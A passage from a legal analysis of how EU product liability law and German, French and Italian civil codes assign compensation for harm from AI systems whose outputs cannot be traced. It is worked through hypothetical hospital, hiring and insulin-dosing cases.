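Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to disclose in the instructions for use that the monitor "may become less sensitive over time", but this warning does not make an unsafe monitor safe.

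A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. This could help claimants greatly with ordinary software, since every copy of a version is identical. Copies of an adaptive system diverge as each learns from its own users, so a proven defect in one hospital's copy is weaker evidence of a defect in another's.

### Obtaining the evidence

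Civil-law countries traditionally give a claimant little access to the other side's documents. But under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets are not exempt, but the court can restrict who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the raw material is a very long log.

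According to the recitals, the defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. This would cover a table of every alarm in a given month. It probably would not cover running the patient's data through an old version of the system, because that produces new evidence. For such a test, the claimant would need a court-appointed expert under national procedure.

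The Directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties, and the hospital that holds many of the logs is often not a defendant. A German patient can inspect her own medical file under section 630g BGB, but the file may not record which software version was running.

A claimant also has only three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company, and generally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. The AI Act's ten-year retention period for technical documentation fits these limits fairly well, but logs need only be kept for six months, so they may be gone before the patient first speaks to a lawyer.

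### What the court presumes

Article 10(1) keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The rest of the article provides rebuttable presumptions, under which the court takes a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A vendor that withholds its test results has failed to disclose evidence, but a truthful answer of "we do not know why the system did this" is not a failure to disclose. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An infusion pump that suddenly delivers ten times the set dose would be similar, and the presumption would apply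 even if the cause were unexplained.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes under Article 10(3) that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical for that defect.

Article 10(4) comes closest to addressing untraceable outputs. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, would face excessive difficulty in proving them. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such difficulty, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to prove it. A vendor that discloses everything but still cannot explain the output can therefore face the same presumption as one whose system is merely hard to understand.

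A claimant who cannot prove a defect must still show that one is likely. Statistics and repeated tests can do this by showing that a system fails too often, even if they don't reveal the reason. Because of this requirement, the burden of proof is not completely reversed, and a patient who can show only that her condition worsened while an AI system was running will lose. The Directive does not define "likely". Its natural meaning is "more probable than not", which would be a much lower standard than the firm conviction a German judge normally needs.

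### Whether a breach of Article 13 or 14 creates a presumption

No court has yet decided whether Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are mandatory safety requirements within Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive. Article 14 very probably is in cases of physical injury, because it states that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. The Directive's recitals also apply the presumption of defectiveness to products that lack legally required means of logging, such as those required by Article 12 of the AI Act.

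Whether a breach of Article 13 triggers the presumption of defectiveness depends on which clause the provider breached. If the instructions omit that a monitor works poorly for elderly patients, an elderly patient should benefit from the presumption, because that information is meant to prevent injury. Omitting the provider's postal address should not have the same effect.

For the presumption to apply, the product itself must also be non-compliant. A hospital that assigns an untrained overseer breaches Article 26, but this creates no presumption against the vendor. A single output that nobody can explain does not create one either, because it does not by itself breach Article 13 or 14. A claimant has a much stronger case against an alarm system whose sensitivity changes without anyone being able to notice.

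Proving the breach may still be difficult. Article 14 requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", and a vendor that follows a future harmonised standard will also benefit from a presumption that it complies with the Act. Many claimants will do better if they also rely on Article 10(4) of the Directive.

The start dates will also limit this route for some years. The Directive's rules begin to apply just under a year before the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems and almost 20 months before those for Annex I products, which include many medical devices.

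| When the system first reaches the market | Liability rules | Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | 1985 directive | Only after a later significant change in design |
| From 9 December 2026 until the high-risk duties begin | Revised Directive | Only after a later significant change in design |
| Once the duties begin (2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I) | Revised Directive | Apply from the start |

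A monitor launched in March 2027 may therefore never fall under Articles 13 and 14, unless it is meant for public authorities. A patient it injures can rely on other safety law, such as the Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires software to work reliably and repeatably. She could also argue that the public was entitled to expect effective oversight by 2027, because the legislature had already described it. The vendor would reply that the legislature postponed the duty because the standards were not ready, and a court might well accept that.

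### Defences and continuing control

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence could have shielded manufacturers of adaptive systems from liability for drift, which by definition arises after release. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence where the defect is due to software, a related digital service, a substantial modification or a lack of updates needed for safety, provided that cause was within the manufacturer's control.

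Control is easy to establish for most current systems. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company. The recitals expressly mention defects that come from machine-learning algorithms within the manufacturer's control. The vendor of the monitor that learns from nurses' feedback therefore cannot blame that feedback for a defect that appeared in the monitor's third year.

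Article 13 of the revised Product Liability Directive prohibits a court from reducing the vendor's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. If an exhausted nurse overlooked a warning on a badly designed screen, the vendor still owes the patient full compensation. This gives some protection against the moral crumple zone, at least in the patient's claim, although the vendor may later try to recover money from the hospital under national law. The court can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom she is responsible. A contract cannot exclude the vendor's liability to the injured person.

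The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) is the one most likely to matter for untraceable drift. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is irrelevant. The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a vendor that keeps updating its system must keep up with new test methods.

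A defect can also be discoverable even if no one can explain it. If a few thousand test cases would have revealed the drift, the defence fails, even if no expert could have said what caused it. The defence is more likely to succeed for teams of interacting agents, for which Nannini and colleagues found no validated methods of measuring drift.

### Germany, France and Italy

Germany has adopted its law in time for the 9 December deadline. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that parliament passed the law that week. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and allows consumers to claim for lost data.

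France has moved more slowly. Its existing rules are in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the *Code civil* (Legal 500, *France*). In December 2025, the member of parliament Sacha Houlié was still asking the government when it would introduce a bill (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar for comment in January 2026.

Kowalski found that this draft did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of companies that make software components. The ministry also chose not to extend the code's list of factors for judging a defect, because it considered the existing wording broad enough. Kowalski accepts this, since French courts do not interpret "defect" narrowly. However, a claimant would have to rely on the Directive to argue that continued learning is relevant, because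 the code's list does not mention it.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but she may be able to claim against the state for losses caused by the delay. Courts must also interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A French judge could probably treat software as a product this way. The presumptions would be harder to read into the old text, though French courts can already infer a defect or a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence.

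Articles 114 to 127 of Italy's Consumer Code implement the 1985 directive and will continue to govern older products. For products launched from 9 December, a claimant's lawyer should first check whether a decree adapting the code is in force.

All three countries allowed the development-risk defence under the 1985 directive. France excluded it for products derived from the human body, and Germany has a separate liability regime for medicines, but neither exception concerns AI. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether. Article 18 of the revised directive allows countries to keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and to introduce new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it. A country could therefore exclude the defence for adaptive medical software, for example.

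### The hospital patient's claim

In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, an update to System A lowers an elderly patient's risk score, so System C applies a looser threshold and sounds the alarm late. Suppose C's vendor first marketed it in September 2028, this happens in Germany in 2029, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. The figures below are invented.

The claimant can prove the damage from her medical file, but choosing whom to sue is harder. A has become more accurate, so it is difficult to call it defective, though she might still argue that A's vendor gave no proper notice of the update. Her claim over C is stronger. Article 7(2)(d) concerns the effect of other products on the one in question, which helps her against C but not against A. C is also an alarm, and Article 7(2)(i) takes into account whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

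C's vendor will reply that C worked as designed when it gave a score of 4%, and that every alarm involves a trade-off, because a threshold that catches every emergency would cause constant false alarms. To make her claim plausible, the patient submits the file and a doctor's opinion that her pulse and blood pressure were already worrying three hours before the alarm. The court then orders the vendor to disclose its monitoring data. The data show that C raised the alarm in time for 90% of deteriorating patients over 75 before A's update, but only for 78% afterwards. A vendor can defend a trade-off that it chose and tested, but this drop came with another company's update and will be hard to defend.

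The data may be enough to show that a defect is likely, as Article 10(4) requires. The patient has another argument if C's screen never showed the nurses which threshold was in use. The nurses took the absence of an alert as reassurance, although it was less reassuring than before. The missing information is arguably a breach of Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act, because the nurses could not correctly interpret the output without it. If so, the court would presume the defect under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive.

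An expert can then run the patient's recorded readings through a saved copy of C. The alarm sounds at 2:10 with the old score of 7% and at 5:10 with 4%. This proves the three-hour delay, but not that the delay caused her to lose kidney function. Suppose that 65 of 100 comparable patients keep their kidney function if doctors treat them promptly, and 20 do if treatment starts three hours later. Assuming that delay never helps anyone, prompt treatment would have preserved kidney function in 45 (56%) of the 80 patients who lose it after late treatment.

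Under the ordinary German standard, the claimant would lose, because a 56% chance that the late alarm caused her loss of kidney function is not enough. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link if organ damage is a typical result of a late alarm. If the judge doubts this, the claimant can argue under Article 10(4) that the link is at least likely. The vendor would then have to prove that she would have lost her kidney function anyway, which a 44% chance does not prove.

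| Element | What the patient must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Permanent kidney damage | Nothing |
| Defect | A breach of a relevant safety requirement, or excessive difficulty of proof and a likely defect | That C was defective |
| Causal link | That such damage is typical of the defect, or excessive difficulty of proof and a likely link | That the defect caused the damage |

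The remaining defences of C's vendor look weak. The vendor could have updated C's threshold, so a missing safety update was within its control under Article 11(2)(c), even if C became defective only when A changed and the vendor does not control the hospital that connected the two. The development-risk defence also fails, because testing C on altered scores would have exposed the problem. If the hospital ignored a notice about A's update, the patient may also have a claim against the hospital, but the vendor still owes her the full amount.

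### Why the rejected applicant gets nothing

The rejected job applicant may have better evidence than the patient, because she can cite the vendor's August test and a re-run of her own file. The hiring agent is also software covered by the new rules, and its vendor controls the updates.

She cannot claim compensation under the Directive because she has not suffered any damage listed in Article 6. Her loss is a salary she might have earned, and she may also have suffered discrimination. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. She therefore cannot use the Directive's disclosure rules or presumptions either.

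A narrow exception applies if the rejection caused a medically recognised illness such as depression. That illness would count as personal injury, and she could also claim wages she lost because of it. She would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A court may be reluctant to treat a recruitment tool as unsafe just because a rejection made someone ill, since fair rejections can also cause illness.

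Article 2(4) does not affect her rights under data protection law and national liability rules. She would therefore have to base any claim against the retailer or the vendor on those rights, and in a fault claim she would normally have to prove the cause without being able to rely on the Directive.

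## Applying fault, custody and contract rules in national civil codes

Outside product liability, compensation depends mainly on national law. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*, the Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on AI liability, notably because national legal systems differ so much. The table sets out the main rules in Germany, France and Italy. The last column matters most when nobody can trace an output, because a defendant who bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is missing.

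| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the defendant must prove to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 823(1) BGB | Injury to a protected right, carelessness or intent, and a causal link | Nothing |
| Germany, section 823(2) BGB | Breach of a law meant to protect people like her, damage and a causal link | Often, that it was not at fault |
| Germany, section 831 BGB | That someone working for the defendant unlawfully harmed her on the job | That it chose and supervised that person carefully, or that more care would have made no difference |
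| Germany, sections 280 and 278 BGB | Breach of a duty under a contract or contract negotiations, damage and a causal link | That neither it nor its helpers were at fault |
| France, Articles 1240 and 1241 | Fault, damage and a causal link | Nothing |
| France, Article 1242 | That a thing in the defendant's custody played an active part in the harm | Force majeure; the claimant's own fault can reduce the award |
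| Italy, Article 2050 | That a dangerous activity caused the harm | That it took all suitable measures to prevent the harm |
| Italy, Article 2051 | That a thing in the defendant's custody caused the harm | A fortuitous event, meaning something outside its control that it could not foresee or prevent |

### German courts and the black-box argument

In April 2025 the chatbot of a German beauty clinic told a user that the clinic's two managing directors, who appear as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has specialist training. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish whether the answer came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

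The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument on 12 May 2026, in a judgment available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic had chosen to use and could control. After the association complained, the clinic added an instruction and a keyword filter, and the false answers stopped. The court took this as proof of control, even though nobody could trace how the chatbot reached its answers. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

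Sixteen days later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, reached a similar result in a case about Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews had linked a publishing house to fraud and subscription traps. The court held that they were Google's own content, so Google had directly infringed the publisher's rights and could not rely on the exemptions for companies that only pass on what others have written.

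Both courts ordered the defendant to stop, which does not require proof of carelessness, whereas a claim for damages under section 823(1) does. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says that claimants will often struggle to prove that an operator took too little care. They also cannot easily obtain the evidence. The German chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that disclosure rights are likely to exist mainly in product liability claims and not in fault claims generally.

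A claimant can still win without explaining the output if she finds a careless human decision that led to it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that, in a case about false company information on a website, the Regional Court of Kiel blamed the operator for knowingly using software that was inadequately trained for such cases. A retailer that saw the August test results and kept the hiring agent running would be open to the same criticism. If the claimant finds no human error, the claim fails, because the predominant view, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), is that misconduct by the AI itself cannot be attributed to anyone.

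Some scholars would avoid that result by treating an AI system like an employee or other helper, so that a company could not escape liability by replacing a clerk with software. Section 278 fits poorly because it makes a company liable for its helper's fault, and software cannot be at fault. The analogy works better under section 831, which requires only that the helper acted unlawfully. The company would have to prove that it chose and supervised the system carefully, and the AI Act's oversight duties would be an obvious standard for that care. But section 831 was written for people, and courts have not generally extended it to software. It does apply to the recruiters, and a claimant generally need not identify which of them made the mistake.

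### Whether Articles 13, 14 and 26 are protective laws

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code does not cover purely financial loss, as Wilmer notes in his lecture slides, *KI-Haftungsfragen*. Section 823(2) can, because it requires anyone who breaches a law intended to protect another person to compensate that person. If that law prescribes specific conduct, courts often presume fault from the breach. Wilmer lists this route for AI with a question mark. No court can have settled whether it applies to Articles 13 and 14, because nobody can breach them before December 2027.

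Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a legal blog post, sets out the tests a court would apply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asks whether the provision is at least partly meant to protect individuals against injury to a specific interest, and whether a private claim would fit the general system of liability. For EU legislation, German courts must also follow the Court of Justice of the EU, which has no settled criteria. In *Muñoz* (2002), that court stressed that private claims make EU rules more effective. In *Mercedes-Benz* (2023), a case about manipulated diesel engines, it relied on a "direct link" between the manufacturer and the buyer.

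The blog post argues that two duties of general-purpose model developers pass these tests. One is to respect copyright holders' refusals to let companies train on their work, and the other is to publish a summary of the training data. The post does not discuss human oversight, but its reasoning can apply to the hiring case.

The purpose of Article 14 supports an applicant's claim, because the article expressly aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A direct link between the hiring vendor and the applicant is harder to show, because the vendor has no contact with applicants, whereas a car manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity that reaches the buyer with the car. Article 26 is a better basis for a claim against the retailer, which must assign competent overseers and tell applicants that it uses the system. Article 13 mainly protects deployers,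 since they receive the instructions for use. An applicant could most plausibly invoke it where the vendor concealed a known risk to people like her.

There are two serious objections to treating duties in the AI Act as protective laws under section 823(2) BGB. The first is that the Act leaves enforcement to public authorities. LG München I observed that the Act offers individuals only a complaint to the market surveillance authority, but added that this complaint exists alongside other remedies, and it was not deciding whether a breach can support a claim under section 823(2). The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the BGB deliberately excludes most financial harm caused by carelessness from tort law, and treating every duty in the Act as protective would largely undo that choice for AI. A court could reasonably accept Articles 14 and 26 as protective laws for injuries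 to health and for discrimination, but not for lost income alone.

### When either of two companies may have caused the harm

Under section 830(1), sentence 2, BGB, each of several people is liable if any of them may have caused the harm and nobody can establish which one did. Wilmer lists the rule among those that may apply to AI. Suppose the vendor replaced the hiring agent's model without testing it, and the retailer imported thousands of biased ratings against the instructions. If either mistake alone could have produced the penalty for CV gaps, and one of them certainly did, each company is liable unless it proves that it did not cause the penalty.

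The rule applies only if every defendant acted wrongfully, whether or not that conduct caused the harm, and the harm came from one of them. It does not help the applicant if the penalty might instead have come from a careful update by the model's developer, or if she might have missed the shortlist anyway. The rule can spare her from proving which component was faulty, but she must still prove that somebody's fault affected her.

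French courts take a comparable approach, although the code contains no such rule. *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile* (Leduc, 2025), the French report for an international law conference, gives the example of an elderly person who owns two defective care robots and is injured by one of them, but nobody can tell which. Both manufacturers are liable, because French courts accept alternative causation where the possible defendants face strict liability. In a fault claim, however, a judge can hold the whole group liable only if the claimant proves a fault by each member, under a 2016 decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. A claimant who knows only that one of four companies made a mistake therefore gets nothing in either country.

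### Fault in France

French law is simpler than German law on breaches of the AI Act. Leduc writes that a provider or deployer commits a civil fault simply by failing to meet its duties under the Act, so the claimant need not show that the duty was meant to protect her. French law also compensates purely financial and purely emotional harm. The Cour d'appel de Paris's guidance sheet for practitioners, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?* (2025), likewise says any breach of the Act can be a fault, but warns that there is no settled case law yet. Complying with the Act is not a complete defence, because a court can still find that a careful company would have done more.

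The claimant must still prove that the fault caused her loss. The Cour d'appel de Paris suggests that judges could infer causation from indirect evidence, as Article 1382 of the *Code civil* allows. Leduc adds that French courts follow no fixed test of causation and decide the question so pragmatically that many lawyers call it a matter of feeling. This flexibility can help a claimant who has good statistics but no explanation of the system's output, though it makes the outcome hard to predict.

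Once a claimant proves that one company's fault contributed to the harm, that company owes her full compensation, even if other causes remain unknown. It can then recover a share from any other company that was at fault, but nothing from one that was not. Two companies at fault divide the compensation according to the seriousness of their faults. If neither was at fault, they pay equal shares. Disputes over how much each company contributed are therefore mainly between the companies.

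An older French ruling differs from the German chatbot cases. In 2013 the Cour de cassation refused to hold Google liable when its search box suggested the word *escroc* (crook) beside an insurance company's name. The court reasoned that an automatic process with random results had produced the suggestion, so Google had not intended to say it. The case concerned defamation and insult under the special press law, and Leduc rightly does not read it as excluding ordinary fault. People who design a system to act autonomously may do so carelessly. A search suggestion also differs from an AI overview, which contains whole statements about a company.

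### Custody of a system's structure and of its behaviour

Article 1242 of the *Code civil* would spare the claimant from proving fault. It makes people liable for things in their custody, and the custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. According to Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, judges require that the thing was abnormal and played an active role in the harm. Abnormality may be difficult to show with complex algorithms.

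A robot certainly counts as a thing, but Leduc reports that scholars disagree about software without a body, such as the hiring agent. Some point out that the courts have so far rejected every attempt to narrow the article's scope. Others reply that the concepts of custody and what a thing does were made for physical objects. Reform drafts from the justice ministry in 2017 and the Senate in 2020 would both limit the rule to physical things, but neither has become law.

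If software is covered, the next problem is identifying its custodian. The retailer uses the agent and adjusts its weights, but the vendor updates it and decides how it learns. French courts handle such divided control with a distinction they developed for gas cylinders that exploded during delivery. The carrier had custody of how the cylinder was handled, but the manufacturer could keep custody of its internal structure, which the carrier could not check.

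The Cour d'appel de Paris suggests using the distinction between custody of structure and custody of behaviour to divide liability between provider and deployer. Le Club des juristes instead describes a division between the hardware manufacturer, who has custody of the physical structure, and the software developer, who has custody of the behaviour (the algorithm). The two proposals could lead to opposite results for the same software company, so "custody of behaviour" does not yet reliably identify who is liable.

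The distinction between structure and behaviour also works badly for an adaptive system. Recruiters' ratings changed the hiring agent's behaviour, but only because the vendor built it to learn from them. If a court must locate the fault in one or the other, the applicant again has to prove a cause that nobody can trace. It would be better to treat the capacity to learn as part of the structure. The vendor would then be liable for what the agent learns in normal use, and the retailer for what results from bypassing the vendor's limits.

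### Dangerous activities and custody in Italy

Article 2043 of Italy's *Codice civile* sets out the ordinary fault rule, but two other articles are more useful to someone harmed by an AI system. One of them, Article 2050, covers activities that are dangerous by nature or because of the means used. The claimant must prove the activity and the causal link. The defendant must then prove that it took all suitable measures to avoid the harm.

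Italian courts judge danger by the likelihood and severity of harm, and the AI Act defines risk in much the same way. A claimant can therefore argue that a high-risk system is a dangerous means under Article 2050. This argument is persuasive for a surgical robot but less so for the hiring agent, because the Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk mainly for their effects on fundamental rights. The claimant can, however, cite a helpful legislative precedent. Until 2018, Italy's data protection code applied Article 2050 to the processing of personal data, so the article is not confined to explosives and heavy machinery.

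Article 2051 makes a custodian liable for harm caused by a thing, unless the custodian proves a fortuitous event. In 2022 the joint chambers of the Corte di cassazione, Italy's highest civil court, confirmed that this liability does not depend on fault. If the thing caused the harm but nobody can establish why, the custodian is therefore liable. This rule is the most favourable in the table to victims of an untraceable output. As in France, however, it is disputed whether software alone can be a thing in someone's custody.

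Under Article 2050, a vendor with records showing that it tested its system every month and acted on the results has a real chance of escaping liability, even if it cannot explain the output that caused the harm. Such testing is not enough under Article 2051, because drift inside the system is hardly a fortuitous event.

Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on AI, has been in force since 10 October 2025. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, forbids discrimination through AI at work, and sends lawsuits about how an AI system functions to the ordinary tribunals instead of justices of the peace. It also gave the government a year to issue decrees that could, among other things, redistribute the burden of proof according to a system's class under the AI Act, but it does not itself create a new basis for compensation. A claimant's lawyer should check whether such a decree is in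 force before relying on the civil code alone.

No Italian court appears to have awarded damages under Article 2050 or 2051 for the output of a learning system. The best-known Italian AI rulings of 2025 concerned lawyers who cited nonexistent judgments generated by a chatbot.

### The rejected applicant's claim

Suppose the applicant has a two-year gap in her CV because she was looking after a child. Her evidence is the August test and the re-run of her own file. In the re-run, the agent shortlisted her 18 times in 200 with the gap and 92 without it.

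This is strong evidence that the gap lowered her chances, but weak evidence that it kept her off the shortlist. The agent left her out in 182 runs with the gap and would still have left her out in 108 without it. If a gap never helps a candidate, it caused 74 of the 182 rejections, or 41%. That is too low for a German judge, and also for an Italian one, who asks whether the causal link is more likely than not.

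Even a place on the shortlist would not have guaranteed her the job. If the retailer hires eight of the 80 people on it and each has the same chance, the gap reduced her chance of being hired from 4.6% to 0.9%. French courts compensate a lost chance as a loss in its own right, even when the chance was small. Based on first-year pay of €28,800, the lost 3.7 percentage points are worth about €1,070. Italian courts also compensate lost chances but require them to be serious and appreciable, and a loss of 3.7 points may well be too small. German tort law generally does not compensate lost chances, and section 823(1) would exclude her lost income anyway.

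Equal-treatment law suits her better, because a claim under it depends on whether the retailer put her at a disadvantage, not on whether she would have got the job. EU directives require the same shift in the burden of proof in all three countries. Once the applicant establishes facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

Sex is a protected characteristic but a CV gap is not, so she has to argue indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Suppose 30% of the women who apply have a gap, compared with 10% of the men. Women are then three times as likely to be penalised for one. This would barely show in the overall shortlist rates. At the August test's rates of 20% without a gap and 12% with one, 17.6% of women and 19.2% of men would be shortlisted,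 a difference that could easily be chance among 400 applicants. She should therefore present the figures for gaps instead of the overall rates for women and men.

The retailer's inability to explain the ranking now counts against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that once women showed they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a refusal to disclose anything can support a presumption of discrimination. The retailer could try to show that applicants with gaps perform worse as sales assistants. This will be difficult if it learned of the penalty only from the vendor's test.

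In Germany, the equal-treatment act (AGG) would compensate her for discrimination without proof of fault. If the retailer would not have hired her anyway, the maximum is three months' pay, or €7,200 at €2,400 a month. The act has traditionally allowed only two months from the rejection to make a written claim, so she should not wait for the vendor to re-run her file. The German chapter of Chambers confirms that the AGG covers automated recruitment but notes a lack of case law on compensation, because bias is hard for individuals to prove.

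The French labour code has a longer list of protected characteristics that includes family situation, so she may not need to argue indirect sex discrimination. She has five years from discovering the discrimination to sue, and a judge can order the retailer to preserve or produce evidence before she does. Leduc expects discrimination by recruitment software to be a typical harm from AI without a physical body.

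Italy's equal opportunities code expressly allows claimants to rely on statistics about hiring. In December 2020 a tribunal in Bologna found that the food delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against riders by using software that lowered their ranking when they missed a shift for any reason, including a strike. The company had to pay €50,000 to the trade unions that sued. The case was easier than one about a penalty that the software had learned, because the rule that caused the unfair effect was known. No court in the three countries appears to have awarded damages in 2025 or 2026 to an applicant rejected by an AI system.

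If she had spent the two years travelling, equal-treatment law would probably not help her. She would still have a claim under Article 82 GDPR in each country, because the retailer very probably broke the rule against solely automated decisions. She would have to prove that the breach occurred and caused her some actual damage, while the retailer would have to prove that it was not responsible. Her distress at the rejection may count as damage, but awards are often small.

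Her claim against the vendor is much weaker everywhere, because equal-treatment law is directed mainly at the employer and she faces the 41% problem under the general rules. Under its contract with the vendor, the retailer can try to recover what it pays, but a cap on the vendor's liability will often prevent the retailer from recovering everything.

### The overseer's own liability

A recruiter who agrees to oversee an AI system does not become its deployer, and she is not at fault for the retailer's failure to train her. Her appointment can still expose her to liability, because it records that she was supposed to notice the problem. In Germany, someone who takes over a safety task at work can owe a duty of care to the people that task protects.

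An overseer's risk of personal liability depends largely on the type of harm. A hospital overseer who ignores an alarm may harm a patient's health, which section 823(1) BGB protects. A recruiter who overlooks an applicant's low rank usually causes only financial loss, and the employer pays any compensation under the AGG.

Employment law limits the exposure, in different ways:

| Country | Can the injured person sue the employee? | What can the employer recover from the employee? |
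|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, under the ordinary rules, but the employee can ask the employer to cover all or part of the claim | Nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence or intent |
| France | Generally not, if the employee stayed within the limits of the job; intentional crimes are the main exception | Only losses from serious misconduct committed with intent to harm the employer |
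| Italy | Yes, together with the employer | Potentially a share that reflects the employee's fault, subject to special rules for some professions |

France's protection for employees is the strongest of the three countries and dates from the Cour de cassation's *Costedoat* decision in 2000. In Germany, an employee's right to be covered by the employer is worth little if the employer is insolvent. An overseer there therefore has reason to ask whether the company's liability insurance includes her, and an overseer in Italy has even more reason.

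An overseer was careless if a reasonable person in her position would have acted differently. Leduc expects that a judge may excuse a doctor who followed a mistaken diagnosis from a medical AI system with a proven record, since a good doctor would have done the same. A recruiter could make a similar argument if the instructions reported high accuracy and did not mention CV gaps, but not if she had read the August results and kept approving batches in four seconds each.

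If the log shows that the employer gave a human overseer 300 cases an hour, a court should attribute most of the failure to the employer. Her written appointment should therefore state how many cases she can review, that she has the power to suspend the system, and that the employer will cover claims against her, except those for intentional wrongdoing.

### Whose contract an agent makes

An AI agent that offers shifts, orders goods or accepts a price may bind the company that uses it, but cannot itself be a party to the contract. The Europe-wide chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says that the company that deploys the agent generally bears responsibility. The German chapter, however, calls attribution largely unresolved for agents that negotiate and conclude contracts on their own.

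German case law on simpler systems supports attributing a system's declarations to its user. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about an airline's automated booking system, that the declaration comes from the company using the system, not from the computer. Its meaning depends on how a human recipient could reasonably understand it, not on how the software processed it. This approach works even if nobody knows why an AI agent made an offer, because the other side relies on the offer, not the reasoning behind it.

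It is harder to decide when the company can withdraw from the contract. In 2005 the same court let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop priced at €245 because software had corrupted the intended price of €2,650. The seller could prove what it had meant to charge. When an agent sets prices itself, there may be no intended price to compare with the one it charged, and a poor decision by the agent looks more like a bad bargain than an error in stating the price. A company that wants to be able to cancel should record the price limits it gave the agent.

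The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024, lets the parties agree on whose action an automated system's output counts as. If they have not agreed, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system to produce it. The other party may not rely on that action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

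Suppose the temp agency normally pays €18 an hour and its agent offers a worker €20. The agency is bound, since €20 is a plausible rate for an unpopular shift. If the agent offers €180, the worker should realise the offer is a mistake and, under the Model Law, could not insist on that rate. The answer is the same whether the fault lay in the model, a recruiter's setting or a corrupted database.

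## Comparing rules proposed for harm that nobody can trace

The patient injured by the late alarm can at least show that something got worse. Compensating someone is harder when experts examine everything and still find neither a mistake nor a cause. EU institutions and legal scholars have proposed several rules that bear on such cases, and an invented example shows how they differ.

In 2029 a hospital uses an AI agent to control the insulin pumps in its intensive care unit. The vendor runs and updates the agent on its own servers, and the agent also learns from nurses' corrections. One night it gives a patient the highest dose his doctors have allowed, although a careful nurse who saw the same readings would have given less. His blood sugar collapses, and he suffers brain damage that will cost him €3 million in care and lost earnings.

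The logs are complete, and the vendor saved the version in use. An expert replays the night 10,000 times, and the agent gives a dangerous dose in 20 runs. Replacing the model, the nurses' corrections and the hospital's settings one at a time keeps the number of dangerous doses close to 20, so none of them alone explains the dose. The agent's error rate is about the same on other nights, while nurses who set doses by hand make a comparable mistake on about 50 nights in 10,000. Neither company seems to have broken a rule. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the vendor could argue that an agent safer than nurses is not defective.

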